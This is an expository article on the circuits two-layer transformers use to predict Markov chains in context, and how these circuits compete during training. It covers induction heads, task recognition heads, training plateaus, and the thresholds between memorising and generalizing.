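For unigram inference, the first feedforward layer only has to turn these frequencies into a prediction. The network exponentiates its final scores to get probabilities, so the scores should be the logarithms of the frequencies. A feedforward layer can approximate a logarithm, which a weighted sum can't compute. The layer's output goes straight to the final scores. The current state affects the prediction only as one of the eight states in the average.

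Unigram retrieval starts from the same average, but the feedforward layers then produce one row of a stored matrix, using the average to identify the matrix and the current state to identify the row. Both feedforward layers contribute in the trained networks. The second is probably helpful but not essential, because the one-layer network that Gibson and colleagues trained lacked only the two bigram phases and so still showed unigram retrieval.

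### The statistical induction head

Averaging single states loses their order, so bigram inference needs a different first step. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Edelman and colleagues named the statistical induction head, which averages over all earlier occurrences.

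A construction with explicit weights shows that two attention layers are enough. Each position has a vector with three blocks, the first of which holds the position's own state. The first attention layer puts all its weight on the previous position and copies that position's state into the second block. The second attention layer compares the current state with the second block at every position, averages the states at the positions that match, and writes the result into the third block.

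Here is the circuit at work on the same eight states. The current state is the A at position 8.

| Position | State | Previous state, copied by the first layer | Weight in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 |
| 4 | C | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |
| 6 | B | A | 1/3 |
| 7 | C | B | 0 |
| 8 | A | C | 0 |

The second layer puts its weight on positions 2, 4 and 6, whose states are B, C and B. The average is therefore two thirds B and one third C, which is how often each state has followed A. Adding the pseudo-counts of bigram inference would change the probabilities to 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C.

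The networks that Gibson and colleagues trained work in much the same way. A vector of 64 numbers has room for three separate sets of ten states, so the copied state need not interfere with the original one. However, the second attention layer takes its input mainly from the first feedforward layer, which an induction head doesn't strictly need. Gibson and colleagues suggest that this layer may clean up the information about each pair. The second feedforward layer then supplies the logarithms.

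### The task recognition head

Bigram retrieval also begins by copying the previous state to each position. After that, the second attention layer averages over the whole context instead of looking for matches. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit the task recognition head and summarise it in two equations:

$$\varphi_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda(x_{i-1},x_i), \qquad \hat{P}_t = \psi(x_t,\varphi_t).$$

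The first attention and feedforward layers compute the function $\lambda$, which embeds a pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages the embeddings into one vector, $\varphi_t$, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. The second feedforward layer, $\psi$, combines this vector with the current state to produce the prediction $\hat{P}_t$.

The embedding of a pair must be nonlinear, because averaging a linear embedding over the context loses the information about which state follows which. A linear embedding of a pair is a sum $u(x_{i-1}) + v(x_i)$, so its average is the average of $u$ plus the average of $v$. Both averages depend only on how often each state occurs, apart from small effects at the two ends of the sequence.

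For example, a chain that always cycles from A to B to C and one that always cycles from A to C to B both spend a third of their time in each state, so any linear embedding has the same average for both. A feedforward layer can contain a unit that is active only if the previous state is A and the current one is B. Its average is 1/3 for the first chain and 0 for the second. An attention layer can't compute such a unit by itself because its output is a weighted average of linear maps of its inputs, so the circuit needs the first feedforward layer.

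An average of embeddings is well suited to recognising a chain. The log-likelihood in bigram retrieval is a sum over transitions, so dividing it by the context length gives an average:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathcal{L}_B(k) \approx \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=2}^{t}\ln T^{(k)}_{x_{i-1}x_i}.$$

If the embedding had one coordinate for each training chain, equal to $\ln T^{(k)}_{x_{i-1}x_i}$, the pooled vector would measure how well each chain fits the context per transition. Averaging can therefore preserve everything needed to compare the chains. The real networks need not use these coordinates, and with more than 64 chains they couldn't give each chain its own.

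### Removing one connection at a time

Gibson and colleagues found these circuits by changing what one layer receives from another while leaving the rest of its input alone, which is possible because the layers' outputs add up. Their network has 23 such connections between layers, counting the queries, keys and values of the attention layers separately.

The researchers ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector carried by every connection. They then reran the sequences, each time replacing one connection's vector with its average over all 512. This keeps the connection's typical signal but removes information specific to each sequence. The importance of a connection is the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. The first version of each circuit kept only connections with a normalised importance above 0.25.

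A connection can look unimportant when tested alone if another one does the same job. Gibson and colleagues therefore also cut all the connections outside a circuit at once, and tried adding or removing single connections. As a result, they slightly changed three of the four circuits. In the final circuits, removing any connection worsened the match with the full network, and adding one improved it only slightly.

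Gibson and colleagues traced the inference circuits in networks trained on 1,024 chains and the retrieval circuits in networks trained on 32. For bigram retrieval with 64 or 128 chains, the simple circuit fits much less well, and the match recovers only after many more connections are restored. They associate this complication with networks trained on more than about 94 chains, the threshold above which networks learn bigram inference first. That can't be the whole explanation if the complication also appears at 64 chains, which is below the threshold.

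### Replacing the pooled vector

A more direct test is to give a network the pooled vector from a different sequence. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on sequences from one chain and recorded the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the same network on sequences from another chain, replacing that layer's output with the recorded vectors.

The network's predictions closely matched those of an ideal predictor that identifies the chain from the first sequence but takes the current state from the second. So the network used the transition matrix of the chain that supplied the vector, and the row for the second sequence's current state. The first feedforward layer still passed on the latest pair from the second sequence, but this hardly affected which matrix the network used.

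The experiment also works in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains. The circuit there may be more complicated than the traced one, but the pooled vector still determines the chain. In the unigram retrieval phase, replacing the output of the first attention layer has a similar effect. Both retrieval rules therefore seem to depend on one vector that identifies the chain.

### What the vector contains

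Identifying one of $K$ equally common chains takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains and 7 for 128. Gibson and colleagues estimated that the pooled vector's information about the chain rises towards this limit during training. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors for different chains start as overlapping clouds and become separate clusters.

Gibson and colleagues estimated the information indirectly. They recorded the embedding of each possible pair and used a Gaussian approximation to calculate how the average of 128 such embeddings would vary for each chain. They left the 64-chain network out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, a drop they consider an artefact of the method.

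A vector could identify the chain in two ways. It could represent the posterior over stored chains, or it could hold the transition frequencies, which the second feedforward layer would then match to a chain. To distinguish between these possibilities, Gibson and colleagues trained two linear decoders on the vectors, one to identify the chain and the other to recover the transition frequencies.

The decoders' raw accuracy would be hard to interpret, because a vector that is good for one purpose also contains information useful for the other. Gibson and colleagues therefore built two sets of reference vectors, one optimised for each purpose. On their scale, a decoder scores 0 if the network's vectors work as well as those optimised for the decoder's purpose, and 1 if they work only as well as those optimised for the other.

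The score for recovering transition frequencies was above 1 for every network tested. The score for identifying the chain was below 1 when the number of chains was small enough for the network's width. This supports the view that the vector represents the posterior. With more chains, neither score was below 1, so the decoder results don't establish what the vector represents in that case.

The equation for $\varphi_t$ averages one embedding per pair, so the pooled vector is always a compressed table of pair frequencies. Judging by the decoders, the compression appears to keep the differences between stored chains and discard much of the rest.

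### Earlier evidence from attention maps and neurons

Park and colleagues had already found signs of these circuits. They trained a network with one attention head per layer on 64 chains and plotted each position's attention weights.

| Training step | Rule that fits the predictions | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | unigram inference | most of the context | mostly uniform |
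| 855 | bigram inference | almost only the previous state | states that followed the current state before |
| 110,133 | bigram retrieval | the previous state and partly the current one | mostly uniform again |

The attention map at step 855 is what an induction head should produce, and the one at step 110,133 fits the task recognition head. Park and colleagues suggested that the second layer might be counting the transitions that the first passes on. However, an attention map shows only where a layer gets its information, not what the network does with it. Park and colleagues noted that causal experiments could help confirm their interpretation, and the vector replacement by Gibson and colleagues is one such experiment.

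Park and colleagues also looked for stored matrices in the 256 neurons of the second feedforward layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They passed each vector on its own through the final steps of the network to get a probability distribution over the ten states. Then, for each of 100 random rows from the training matrices, they found the neuron with the closest distribution.

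| Number of chains | KL divergence, rows from training | KL divergence, rows from unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Rows from unseen chains are a better baseline than an untrained network for judging what a network has stored, since no network could have stored those rows. The difference between training rows and unseen rows is clear for the network trained on four chains, small for 64 and almost absent for 2,048. An untrained network scored 0.34, close to the 0.37 of a uniform guess, and comparing against it would make even the network trained on 2,048 chains seem to have stored something.

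Choosing the best of 256 neurons also makes the match look better than it is. By a rough calculation, the closest of 256 random rows would be about 0.15 nats away. The result for 2,048 chains is no better than that, which is consistent with that network using bigram inference. The result for 64 chains is only a little better, even though that network had reached bigram retrieval.

Examining single neurons is probably a poor way to find stored matrices when there are many chains. Four chains have 40 rows, but 64 chains have 640, which is more than the number of neurons. Park and colleagues found that with more chains, the activity is spread over more neurons, and more of them must be combined to reproduce a row. This test can therefore miss a matrix that the network has stored. The result for four chains is still reasonable evidence of storage, especially since the difference between seen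 and unseen rows emerges as the network enters the bigram retrieval phase.

### What a longer context does to the averages

Apart from unigram inference, whose average soon stops being useful, the circuits gain from context in different ways. For a long sequence from chain $k$, the pooled vector of the task recognition head settles at

$$\bar\varphi^{(k)} = \sum_{i,j}\pi^{(k)}_i\,T^{(k)}_{ij}\,\lambda(i,j),$$

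which is the average embedding, weighted by how often the chain makes each transition. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the variance around this point shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Going from 25 to 400 transitions therefore makes the typical deviation four times smaller, while the distances between the chains' central points stay the same. Once the deviations are small compared with those distances, the network can tell the chains apart reliably, and more context adds little.

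On an unseen chain, the vector also settles, but usually at a point that doesn't correspond to any stored chain. In training, vectors between the central points come mostly from short contexts, where the right prediction is a blend of several chains' rows. The network may therefore keep blending rows on an unseen chain, which would support the explanation of early ascent that doesn't involve a gate. The vector replacement experiment doesn't test this.

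The ideal rule avoids this by adding up the evidence instead of averaging it. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* constructs a related circuit, which averages evidence about which past positions matter and multiplies the average by a learned constant. For a given average, the length of the context doesn't affect how firm the circuit's conclusion is.

The induction head averages only over matching positions, which make up about a tenth of the context in a ten-state chain. Its average therefore approaches the true transition row slowly, whether or not the model has stored the chain.

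This assumes that the second attention layer ignores every position that doesn't match. Real attention weights are never exactly zero. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what happens if a matching position gets $e^\beta$ times the weight of any other. For an ordinary Markov chain, their formula becomes

$$P(x_{t+1}=j) = \frac{e^{\beta}c_{ij} + (n_j - c_{ij})}{e^{\beta}c_i + (N - c_i)},$$

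where $i$ is the current state, $N$ is the number of positions that have a predecessor, and $n_j$ is the number of those in state $j$. The prediction is a blend of bigram and unigram counts. In the eight-state example with $e^\beta = 20$, it is 0.05 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.33 for C. A gets a small probability even though it has never followed A, much as it would with a pseudo-count.

This blending stays equally strong as the context grows, whereas the effect of a pseudo-count fades. If $e^\beta = 100$ and a tenth of the positions match, the matching positions get 92% of the weight, whether the context has 400 states or 4,000. In ideal bigram inference, the pseudo-counts' share falls from about a fifth after 400 states to about 2% after 4,000. A fixed $\beta$ therefore can't suit every context length unless a later layer corrects the result.

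A special token at the start of every sequence solves the problem. The second attention layer can give this token a constant amount of weight, which matters less as matches accumulate. D'Angelo and colleagues found that transformers trained with such a token matched the ideal rule with pseudo-counts, while those trained without it used the blend. The networks of Park and colleagues had no such token. D'Angelo and colleagues trained on a single prediction at the end of each sequence, so their networks could adjust $\beta$ to one context length, whereas a network trained at every position has to compromise between context lengths.

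### Generalizing without an induction head

The task recognition head could also predict unseen chains if each of the 100 possible pairs had its own direction in the pooled vector. The vector would then be a complete table of pair frequencies, and the second feedforward layer could select the current state's row and divide it by its total. This would be bigram inference without the pseudo-counts. An induction head does the selecting and dividing more simply, because its attention weights pick out the relevant positions and already sum to one.

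Gibson and colleagues tested this with a simplified network that had no attention layers. Its first feedforward layer received neighbouring pairs directly. The network averaged that layer's outputs into a vector of adjustable size, and a second feedforward network used the vector to make the prediction. When the number of chains was very large and the vector had at least about 100 entries, the loss on both seen and unseen chains approached that of bigram inference.

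When trained on few chains, the same network beat bigram inference on those chains but did poorly on unseen ones, even when the vector was large enough to hold the whole table. A large enough vector is therefore necessary for this kind of generalization but not sufficient, because training favours recognising the chains when there are few to tell apart.

They found the same in the full transformer when they forced the second attention layer to attend uniformly, so it couldn't form an induction head. All four phases, including bigram inference, appeared once the network's width passed about 100, which is above the standard width of 64. Park and colleagues trained networks of width 256, which is wide enough, so a match with bigram inference wouldn't by itself show that those networks contain an induction head.

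## Competition between circuits during training

A two-layer network can hold any of these circuits, so training must determine which one it uses. Gibson and colleagues explain three boundaries on the map of rules. The change from unigram to bigram inference follows a slow, almost invisible build-up. A race between circuits sets a lower threshold of about 94 chains, and a limit on how many chains the network can store probably sets an upper threshold in the thousands.

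### The plateau before bigram inference

The first evidence on the change from unigram to bigram inference came from networks that could not memorise their training chains, because Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence. They mostly used chains with two or three states and trained two-layer transformers without feedforward layers. The predictions were uniform at first and soon matched unigram inference. The loss then hardly changed for a long time, until it fell sharply to nearly the level of bigram inference. The loss of one-layer networks never showed this second drop. When the next state depended on the last two states, a network with three attention heads per layer moved from uniform predictions to unigram, then bigram, then trigram inference.

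To test whether the unigram stage helps transformers learn the bigram rule, Edelman and colleagues trained them on chains whose state frequencies carry no information. These networks learned bigram inference much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain, so the simpler unigram rule seems to delay learning of the bigram rule.

Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps of training in a simplified model. The first step already moves the second layer towards matching the current state with its earlier occurrences. The first layer begins to favour the previous position only at the second step, because its useful gradient depends on the second layer's progress. They saw signs of the same order in real transformers, though less clearly.

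### A model with two moving parts

Gibson and colleagues developed a fuller theory for the case of unlimited chains. The states are interchangeable here because relabelling them leaves the distribution of chains unchanged, so a single number can replace a learned table that compares every state with every other. This number measures how strongly a state attends to copies of itself. They also replaced the feedforward layers with a weighted sum of four simple predictions. The resulting network has eight adjustable numbers, plus a learned bias for each distance between positions in each attention layer.

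When they trained it, only two of the attention parameters moved much. The first, $\delta$, controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state. At position $i$, the previous position gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+i-1},$$

and the other positions share the rest equally. The second parameter, $\beta$, controls matching in the second layer, where position $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta f_i}$. Here $f_i$ is the share of the first layer's attention at position $i$ that falls on copies of the current state.

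If both parameters are large, the network has an induction head, because $f_i$ is close to 1 wherever the current state came just before position $i$ and close to 0 elsewhere. If both are zero, each layer averages evenly over the context, and the network predicts from state frequencies. The four simple predictions start with a weight of one quarter each. One of them, that the current state will repeat, is usually wrong, and training soon reduces its weight to zero. During the plateau that follows, the other three have a weight of about one third each, and all give roughly the unigram prediction.

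Copying the previous state in the first layer and matching it in the second are useful only together, so their obvious effect on the loss is proportional to the product $\beta\delta$. If this were the only effect, the loss would be flat at the starting point and would fall whether both parameters became positive or both became negative. Making both negative leads away from the induction head.

Gibson and colleagues found two weak correlations in the data that push both parameters in the positive direction.

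The push on $\delta$ exists because the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the same as the state before the current one. States that tend to repeat themselves cause this. If a state follows itself half the time, two occurrences in a row often lead to a third. For two different states, the probability of moving from the first to the second is independent of the probability of moving back, so on average these pairs don't contribute to the effect.

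Training pushes on $\beta$ because even a first layer that spreads its attention evenly retains a trace of the previous state. Suppose position 500 comes just after an occurrence of the current state. The average of the first 500 states includes that occurrence, so the current state's expected share of the average is about 1/500 higher than usual. The second layer can use this excess to favour positions that follow the current state. At position $i$ the excess is about $1/i$, and adding it up over a sequence of length $L$ gives the harmonic sum $H_L = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1L$, which is about $\ln L + 0.58$.

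Writing $u$ for training time, the two parameters at first grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\delta}{du} \approx \frac{F}{3L}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{du} \approx \frac{I\,H_L}{3L}.$$

The constant $F$ equals $(m-1)/(m^2+m)$ for $m$ states, or about 0.08 for ten. The constant $I$ measures how much the transition probabilities differ from the state frequencies. Gibson and colleagues prove that $I$ is never negative for any transition matrix. For ten-state chains, it is also roughly 0.08 if their stationary distributions are treated as uniform. With $L = 1{,}024$, $\beta$ therefore initially grows seven or eight times as fast as $\delta$, which fits the earlier finding that the second layer learns first.

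The gradient on $\delta$ comes mainly through the part of the network that predicts from the first layer's average alone, a part the finished induction head does not use. This is compatible with the finding that the unigram rule delays bigram inference, because the same connection can provide the initial gradient on $\delta$ and also reduce the loss enough to slow further progress. The experiment by Edelman and colleagues changed the training data, so it does not separate these two effects.

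### Why the drop looks sudden

The parameters move steadily during the plateau, but the loss barely changes. With $L = 1{,}024$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, according to the linear approximation. Switching from ideal unigram inference to ideal bigram inference at that length would lower it by about 0.3 nats, more than a thousand times as much.

Once both parameters are around 1, further increases change attention much more because of the exponentials in the softmax. At position 1,000, the previous state gets 0.3% of the first layer's attention when $\delta = 1$, 5% when $\delta = 4$ and 52% when $\delta = 7$. More attention to the previous state makes matching more useful, so $\beta$ grows faster, and a higher $\beta$ makes $\delta$ grow faster. The loss then falls steeply until the induction head is complete. This drop is sudden on a loss curve,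 but it follows a long period of steady change in the weights and doesn't depend on a rare accident.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by removing the push on $\delta$. They generated each sequence as usual and then redrew its second-to-last state, which breaks the link between that state and the one to be predicted. Only the product term can then raise $\delta$, at a rate proportional to $\beta$. Since $\beta$ still grows in proportion to training time,

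$$\frac{d\delta}{du} \propto \beta \propto u \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \propto u^2.$$

The reduced network behaved as predicted. On normal sequences both parameters grew linearly, while on the altered ones $\beta$ grew linearly and $\delta$ quadratically.

This contrast does not hold as widely as the theory behind it. In a more ordinary network with learned embeddings, large initial attention weights make $\beta$ grow so quickly that $\delta$ grows roughly quadratically even on normal sequences. With very small initial weights, neither simple growth law holds.

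### Longer training sequences mean a longer wait

The growth rate of $\beta$ also predicts how long the plateau lasts. The drop comes soon after $\beta$ reaches a fixed size, and $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $H_L/L$. If the network makes one prediction at the end of each sequence, the waiting time should therefore grow as

$$\frac{L}{H_L} \sim \frac{L}{\ln L}.$$

Usually, though, the network trains on a prediction at every position, so its gradient is an average over all context lengths up to $L$:

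$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\frac{H_n}{n} \approx \frac{1}{L}\int_1^L \frac{\ln n}{n}\,dn = \frac{(\ln L)^2}{2L}.$$

With a prediction at every position, the waiting time is proportional to $2L/(\ln L)^2$, so increasing $L$ from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait 2.6 times as long. The same increase should make it 3.2 times as long with one prediction per sequence.

Training at every position helps because short contexts give a much stronger push. The sum suggests that the first 32 positions of a 1,024-state sequence supply about 30% of the push but only 3% of the predictions. A circuit that is most useful in long contexts would therefore get much of its initial push from short ones. The 30% figure is rough because the formula is least reliable at very short lengths.

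The waiting times matched the first formula in both the reduced network and a two-layer transformer with the first feedforward layer removed. Gibson and colleagues then tried a network with learned embeddings and a feedforward output layer. The results depended on how they trained it and how it represented position.

| Optimiser | Position encoding | Waiting time when training at every position |
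|---|---|---|
| plain gradient descent | relative position biases | follows the predicted growth with $L$ |
| AdamW | relative position biases | roughly constant |
| AdamW | rotary embeddings | does not follow the prediction |

The theory gives a plausible reason why the networks behind Gibson and colleagues' main map have a plateau, but it can't predict how the plateau's length depends on $L$. Those networks use rotary embeddings, which mix position and content in the same numbers, and the theory doesn't cover this. They are also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. A gradient that is weaker only because the sequences are longer therefore leads to steps of about the same size.

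### The lower threshold is a race

With a finite number of chains, the network can also learn unigram retrieval. As $K$ increases, retrieval takes longer to learn because the network must store more matrices. The induction head takes about the same time to learn regardless of $K$. Gibson and colleagues argue that the lower threshold is where these two times are about equal.

Being slower matters because the circuits share one loss. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions of circuits $a$ and $b$:

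$$P = \theta P_a + (1-\theta)P_b.$$

The loss is $-\ln P$ for the state that actually comes next. Gradient descent therefore changes the gate $\theta$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln P)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{P_a-P_b}{P},$$

so the gate moves towards the circuit that gave the actual next state the higher probability. The gate also scales how much each circuit learns. The gradient for circuit $a$ contains the factor $\theta/P$, and the one for circuit $b$ contains $(1-\theta)/P$.

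For example, suppose circuit $a$ gives the correct state a probability of 0.3 and circuit $b$ gives it 0.1. With $\theta = 0.5$, both factors are 2.5. If the gate moves to 0.95, the factor for $a$ rises to 3.3 and the one for $b$ falls to 0.17. Circuit $b$ now learns at about one fifteenth of its former rate, even if it would eventually have become the better predictor. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead can determine which one forms.

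Gibson and colleagues located the threshold by searching for the smallest $K$ at which the second layer's induction-head attention passed 45% within 10,000 steps. The lowest error on unseen chains drops sharply at the same $K$, so the threshold does not depend only on how they measured attention.

If the circuits are racing, changing the speed at which either one forms should shift the threshold. In one experiment, Gibson and colleagues cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size and trained for ten times as many steps. This delays the induction head without changing what the network computes from a given set of weights, and it roughly doubled the threshold. In another, they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, adding a learned vector for that chain to the input of the second feedforward layer.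 This raised the threshold about tenfold.

The first experiment is the stronger evidence, even though its effect is smaller. Slowing one gradient doesn't change how well either rule predicts, so the doubling can't be explained by the network simply adopting the better rule. That explanation could otherwise account for the threshold, because the point where bigram inference becomes better than unigram retrieval could lie near 94. The ideal versions of the two rules have similar errors at $K = 64$ over much of the sequence, and bigram inference is clearly better at $K = 2{,}048$.

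The effect of supplying the chain's identity is harder to interpret because it also makes retrieval more accurate. The network no longer has to infer the chain from context and only has to look up the right row. The tenfold rise could therefore reflect a better rule as well as a faster one. Checks far from the threshold showed that each change mainly affected the intended circuit.

At $K = 94$, networks trained on the same chains but with different random seeds can end up with different rules. This is also evidence for a race between circuits, since these networks should all end up with the same rule if only the quality of the rules mattered.

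The gating equation assumes that the circuits have separate weights, but both use the first attention layer. Unigram retrieval requires that layer to spread its attention evenly, while the induction head requires it to focus on the previous state. A single attention head can't do both, so the circuits might block each other directly as well as reducing each other's gradients. This conflict probably doesn't set the threshold, since Park and colleagues found little change with 16 heads instead of one.

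### Where the idea of a race came from

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already analysed this kind of competition in a simpler task. They created $K$ random items, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. The network reads $n$ items with their labels, then sees one of them again without its label and must predict it. It can either recall the label from training or copy it from the context. With $n = 100$, networks trained on far fewer than 10,000 items memorised the labels, and those trained on far more learned to copy.

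In their model, a feedforward network memorises, an attention layer copies, and the model adds the two outputs before converting them into a probability. The circuits have no weights in common. They interact only because memorising reduces the errors that copying could learn from. Let $c_K(u)$ be the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. This starts at one half and falls as memorising improves. Nguyen and Reddy show that copying develops only if

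$$U_{\text{copy}} < 2\int_0^{\infty} c_K(u)\,du,$$

where $U_{\text{copy}}$ is the time copying would need if nothing were memorised.

The right-hand side is the total effective training time available for copying. If the feedforward network memorised nothing, $2c_K$ would stay at 1 and effective time would equal actual time. If it memorised everything quickly, the total would be small and copying might never develop. For the feedforward network tested, the total grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$.

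The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to the number of items in the context, $n$, so the threshold number of items should grow as $n^{1/0.7}$, or about $n^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41, which means that doubling $n$ raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

Longer sequences should also raise the lower threshold for Markov chains if they delay the induction head. They would also give unigram retrieval more evidence about the chain. But the delay nearly disappears with AdamW in one of the networks Gibson and colleagues tried, so the exponent from the labelling task may not apply to Markov chains.

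Nguyen and Reddy also explain the split between seeds. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial strength of the attention layer's matching. Small random differences between networks therefore produce large differences in learning time, and near the threshold they determine whether a network learns to copy. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either learned to copy early or did not learn to copy at all.

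Like the induction head, copying begins to form because of an incidental feature of the data. If the context contains slightly more $+1$ labels than $-1$ labels, the missing label is slightly more likely to be $+1$. Reading labels therefore lowers the loss even before the attention layer can find the right one. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context equal numbers of both labels, many networks failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly.

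### The upper threshold is probably a capacity limit

Above the lower threshold, the induction head wins the race, but bigram retrieval can still achieve a lower training loss. Between the two thresholds, the network should therefore change to bigram retrieval if training lasts long enough. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the sudden drop until the training loss fell below that of ideal bigram inference, which is impossible without some memorising. The delay grew with the number of chains approximately as

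$$\Delta u_K \propto (K_2-K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2 \approx 7{,}000.$$

Gibson and colleagues added a small correction to the fit. Without it, the delay would be about three times as long at 3,500 chains as at 1,000, 36 times as long at 6,000, and infinite at 7,000.

No training run could directly confirm this extrapolated threshold. A delay that rises steeply with $K$ but stays finite might fit the same measurements.

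A second estimate of the threshold comes from counting memorised chains. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's loss on each chain with that of ideal bigram inference and counted the chain as memorised if the network's loss was lower by more than 0.001 nats. The loss of networks trained on unlimited chains, which can't memorise any, typically varies by about this much. The share of memorised chains rises along an S-shaped curve during training, and they used the curve to estimate the final share at which it would level off. Extrapolating the decline in this final share beyond 256 chains to zero gives a threshold of about 5,000 chains.

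The two estimates agree reasonably well but are not very independent. Both measure how networks of the same design memorise, and both extrapolate beyond the data. The second extrapolates twice, first to the end of training and then to larger $K$.

The declining share also suggests that having more chains to tell apart somehow makes each one harder to store or retrieve. A network that could store at most 1,000 chains would store 1,000 whether it was trained on 2,000 or 10,000, so the share would never reach zero. If the share does reach zero at $K = 5{,}000$, the number of memorised chains must rise with $K$ and then fall again, which a fixed limit alone would not explain.

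### Finding the bottleneck

Gibson and colleagues looked for the cause in the simplified retrieval network without attention layers. They varied the size of its pooled vector and the depth of its two feedforward networks, the encoder that embeds pairs and the decoder that makes the prediction. For each design, they searched for the number of chains at which the training loss was no longer lower than that of bigram inference.

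| Change to the simplified network | Effect on its threshold |
|---|---|
| Two hidden layers in the encoder instead of one | almost none |
| One hidden layer in the decoder instead of two | about ten times lower |
| A larger vector, up to about 100 numbers | rises roughly exponentially |

Embedding pairs is therefore fairly easy, but producing the right transition probabilities from the vector is hard, especially when the vector has few dimensions and the decoder is shallow. This fits the idea that the feedforward layers hold much of what the network memorises.

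The simplified network is better evidence for the location of the bottleneck than for the value of 7,000. Its standard decoder has two hidden layers, while the corresponding part of the transformer has one. With one hidden layer, its threshold is only in the hundreds, far below either estimate for the transformer. The transformer must have some other advantage, perhaps from connections that the simplified network leaves out.

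Training runs in the search also lasted at most 400,000 steps, so a network that memorised very slowly would look the same as one that couldn't memorise. Slow memorising is a real possibility because little loss is left to remove once bigram inference works well, and each chain appears in only one of every $K$ sequences on average. Gibson and colleagues say the likely cause is a limit on what the network can represent, but they don't claim to have proven it.

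### How timing and capacity fit together

A different kind of theory supported the idea that a network generalizes because it can't memorise everything. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression with a single simplified attention layer, trained on $K$ tasks that are each a list of $d$ coefficients. The simplification makes it possible to calculate the best weights directly, without following the network through training. The model still switches from memorising to generalizing, even though this calculation involves no competition between circuits during training.

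The switch happens at $K = d$ when both the amount of training data and the context are very large. For data without noise, the difference between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks becomes

$$1-\frac{K}{d}\ \text{ if } K<d, \qquad 0\ \text{ if } K>d.$$

The difference arises because, with fewer tasks than dimensions, some directions never occur in the training tasks, and the best weights don't use them. A new task usually has a component in those directions, which the model's predictions leave out. If $K = d/2$, the training tasks cover half of the directions and the difference is one half. Once the tasks cover all directions, information about which tasks were in the training set no longer improves the model's predictions.

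A Bayesian predictor that knew every training task would keep its advantage on those tasks until the number of tasks was exponentially large in $d$. The linear attention layer can't express that predictor's calculation, so it generalizes with far fewer tasks.

In Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, the feedforward network could memorise all the items it had to, up to 50,000, so limited capacity could not explain the change. They did not rule out capacity limits elsewhere. If a network can never fully memorise its training data, the integral in their condition is infinite and copying always develops eventually.

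Gibson and colleagues reconcile the two views by giving each its own threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of chains | 94 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Question it answers | Does bigram inference ever appear? | Does it last indefinitely? |
| Main cause | relative speed of learning | probably storage and decoding |
| Main evidence | changing the speed moves it | two extrapolations and a simplified network |

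In this account, the boundary measured after a fixed amount of training lies somewhere between the two thresholds. It moves up as training continues, as Park and colleagues observed. Capacity can also affect the lower threshold indirectly, because a larger network may memorise faster. This would explain why networks of width 256 needed about 1,024 chains before bigram inference appeared.

The account also suggests two possible reasons why Raventós and colleagues' linear regression networks, trained on a large but finite set of problems, behaved as if any problem were possible. The networks may not have trained long enough to change to retrieval, or they may have been unable to store so many problems. Longer training could distinguish between these explanations only if the networks eventually changed to retrieval.

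### When rival circuits help each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that competing circuits can also help each other form. They trained two-layer transformers without feedforward layers on sequences of labeled images of handwritten characters, each sequence ending with an image to classify.

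At first the networks learned to find the matching image in the context and copy its label. With further training, they moved to a mixed strategy that relies on memorized pairings of images and labels but chooses only among the labels in the context. Both strategies use the same second layer, but the first layer attends to the previous position for copying and to the current position for the mixed strategy.

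Singh and colleagues tested each layer's role in the change of strategy by moving weights between training checkpoints. When they put first-layer weights from an earlier checkpoint into a later one, the later network behaved like the earlier one. When they trained a network with the final second-layer weights in place from the start, copying emerged much as before. The first layer therefore drives the change of strategy, while both strategies use the second layer.

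Singh and colleagues also trained transformers on data where only copying could work. Without the slower, mixed strategy to learn alongside it, copying did not emerge quickly. It did emerge when they fixed the second layer to weights from the middle of a run that had learned only the mixed strategy. The mixed strategy therefore helps copying to form, even though it eventually replaces copying. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

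Singh and colleagues found that copying persisted and the mixed strategy lost its long-term advantage when the image to classify exactly matched one in the context.

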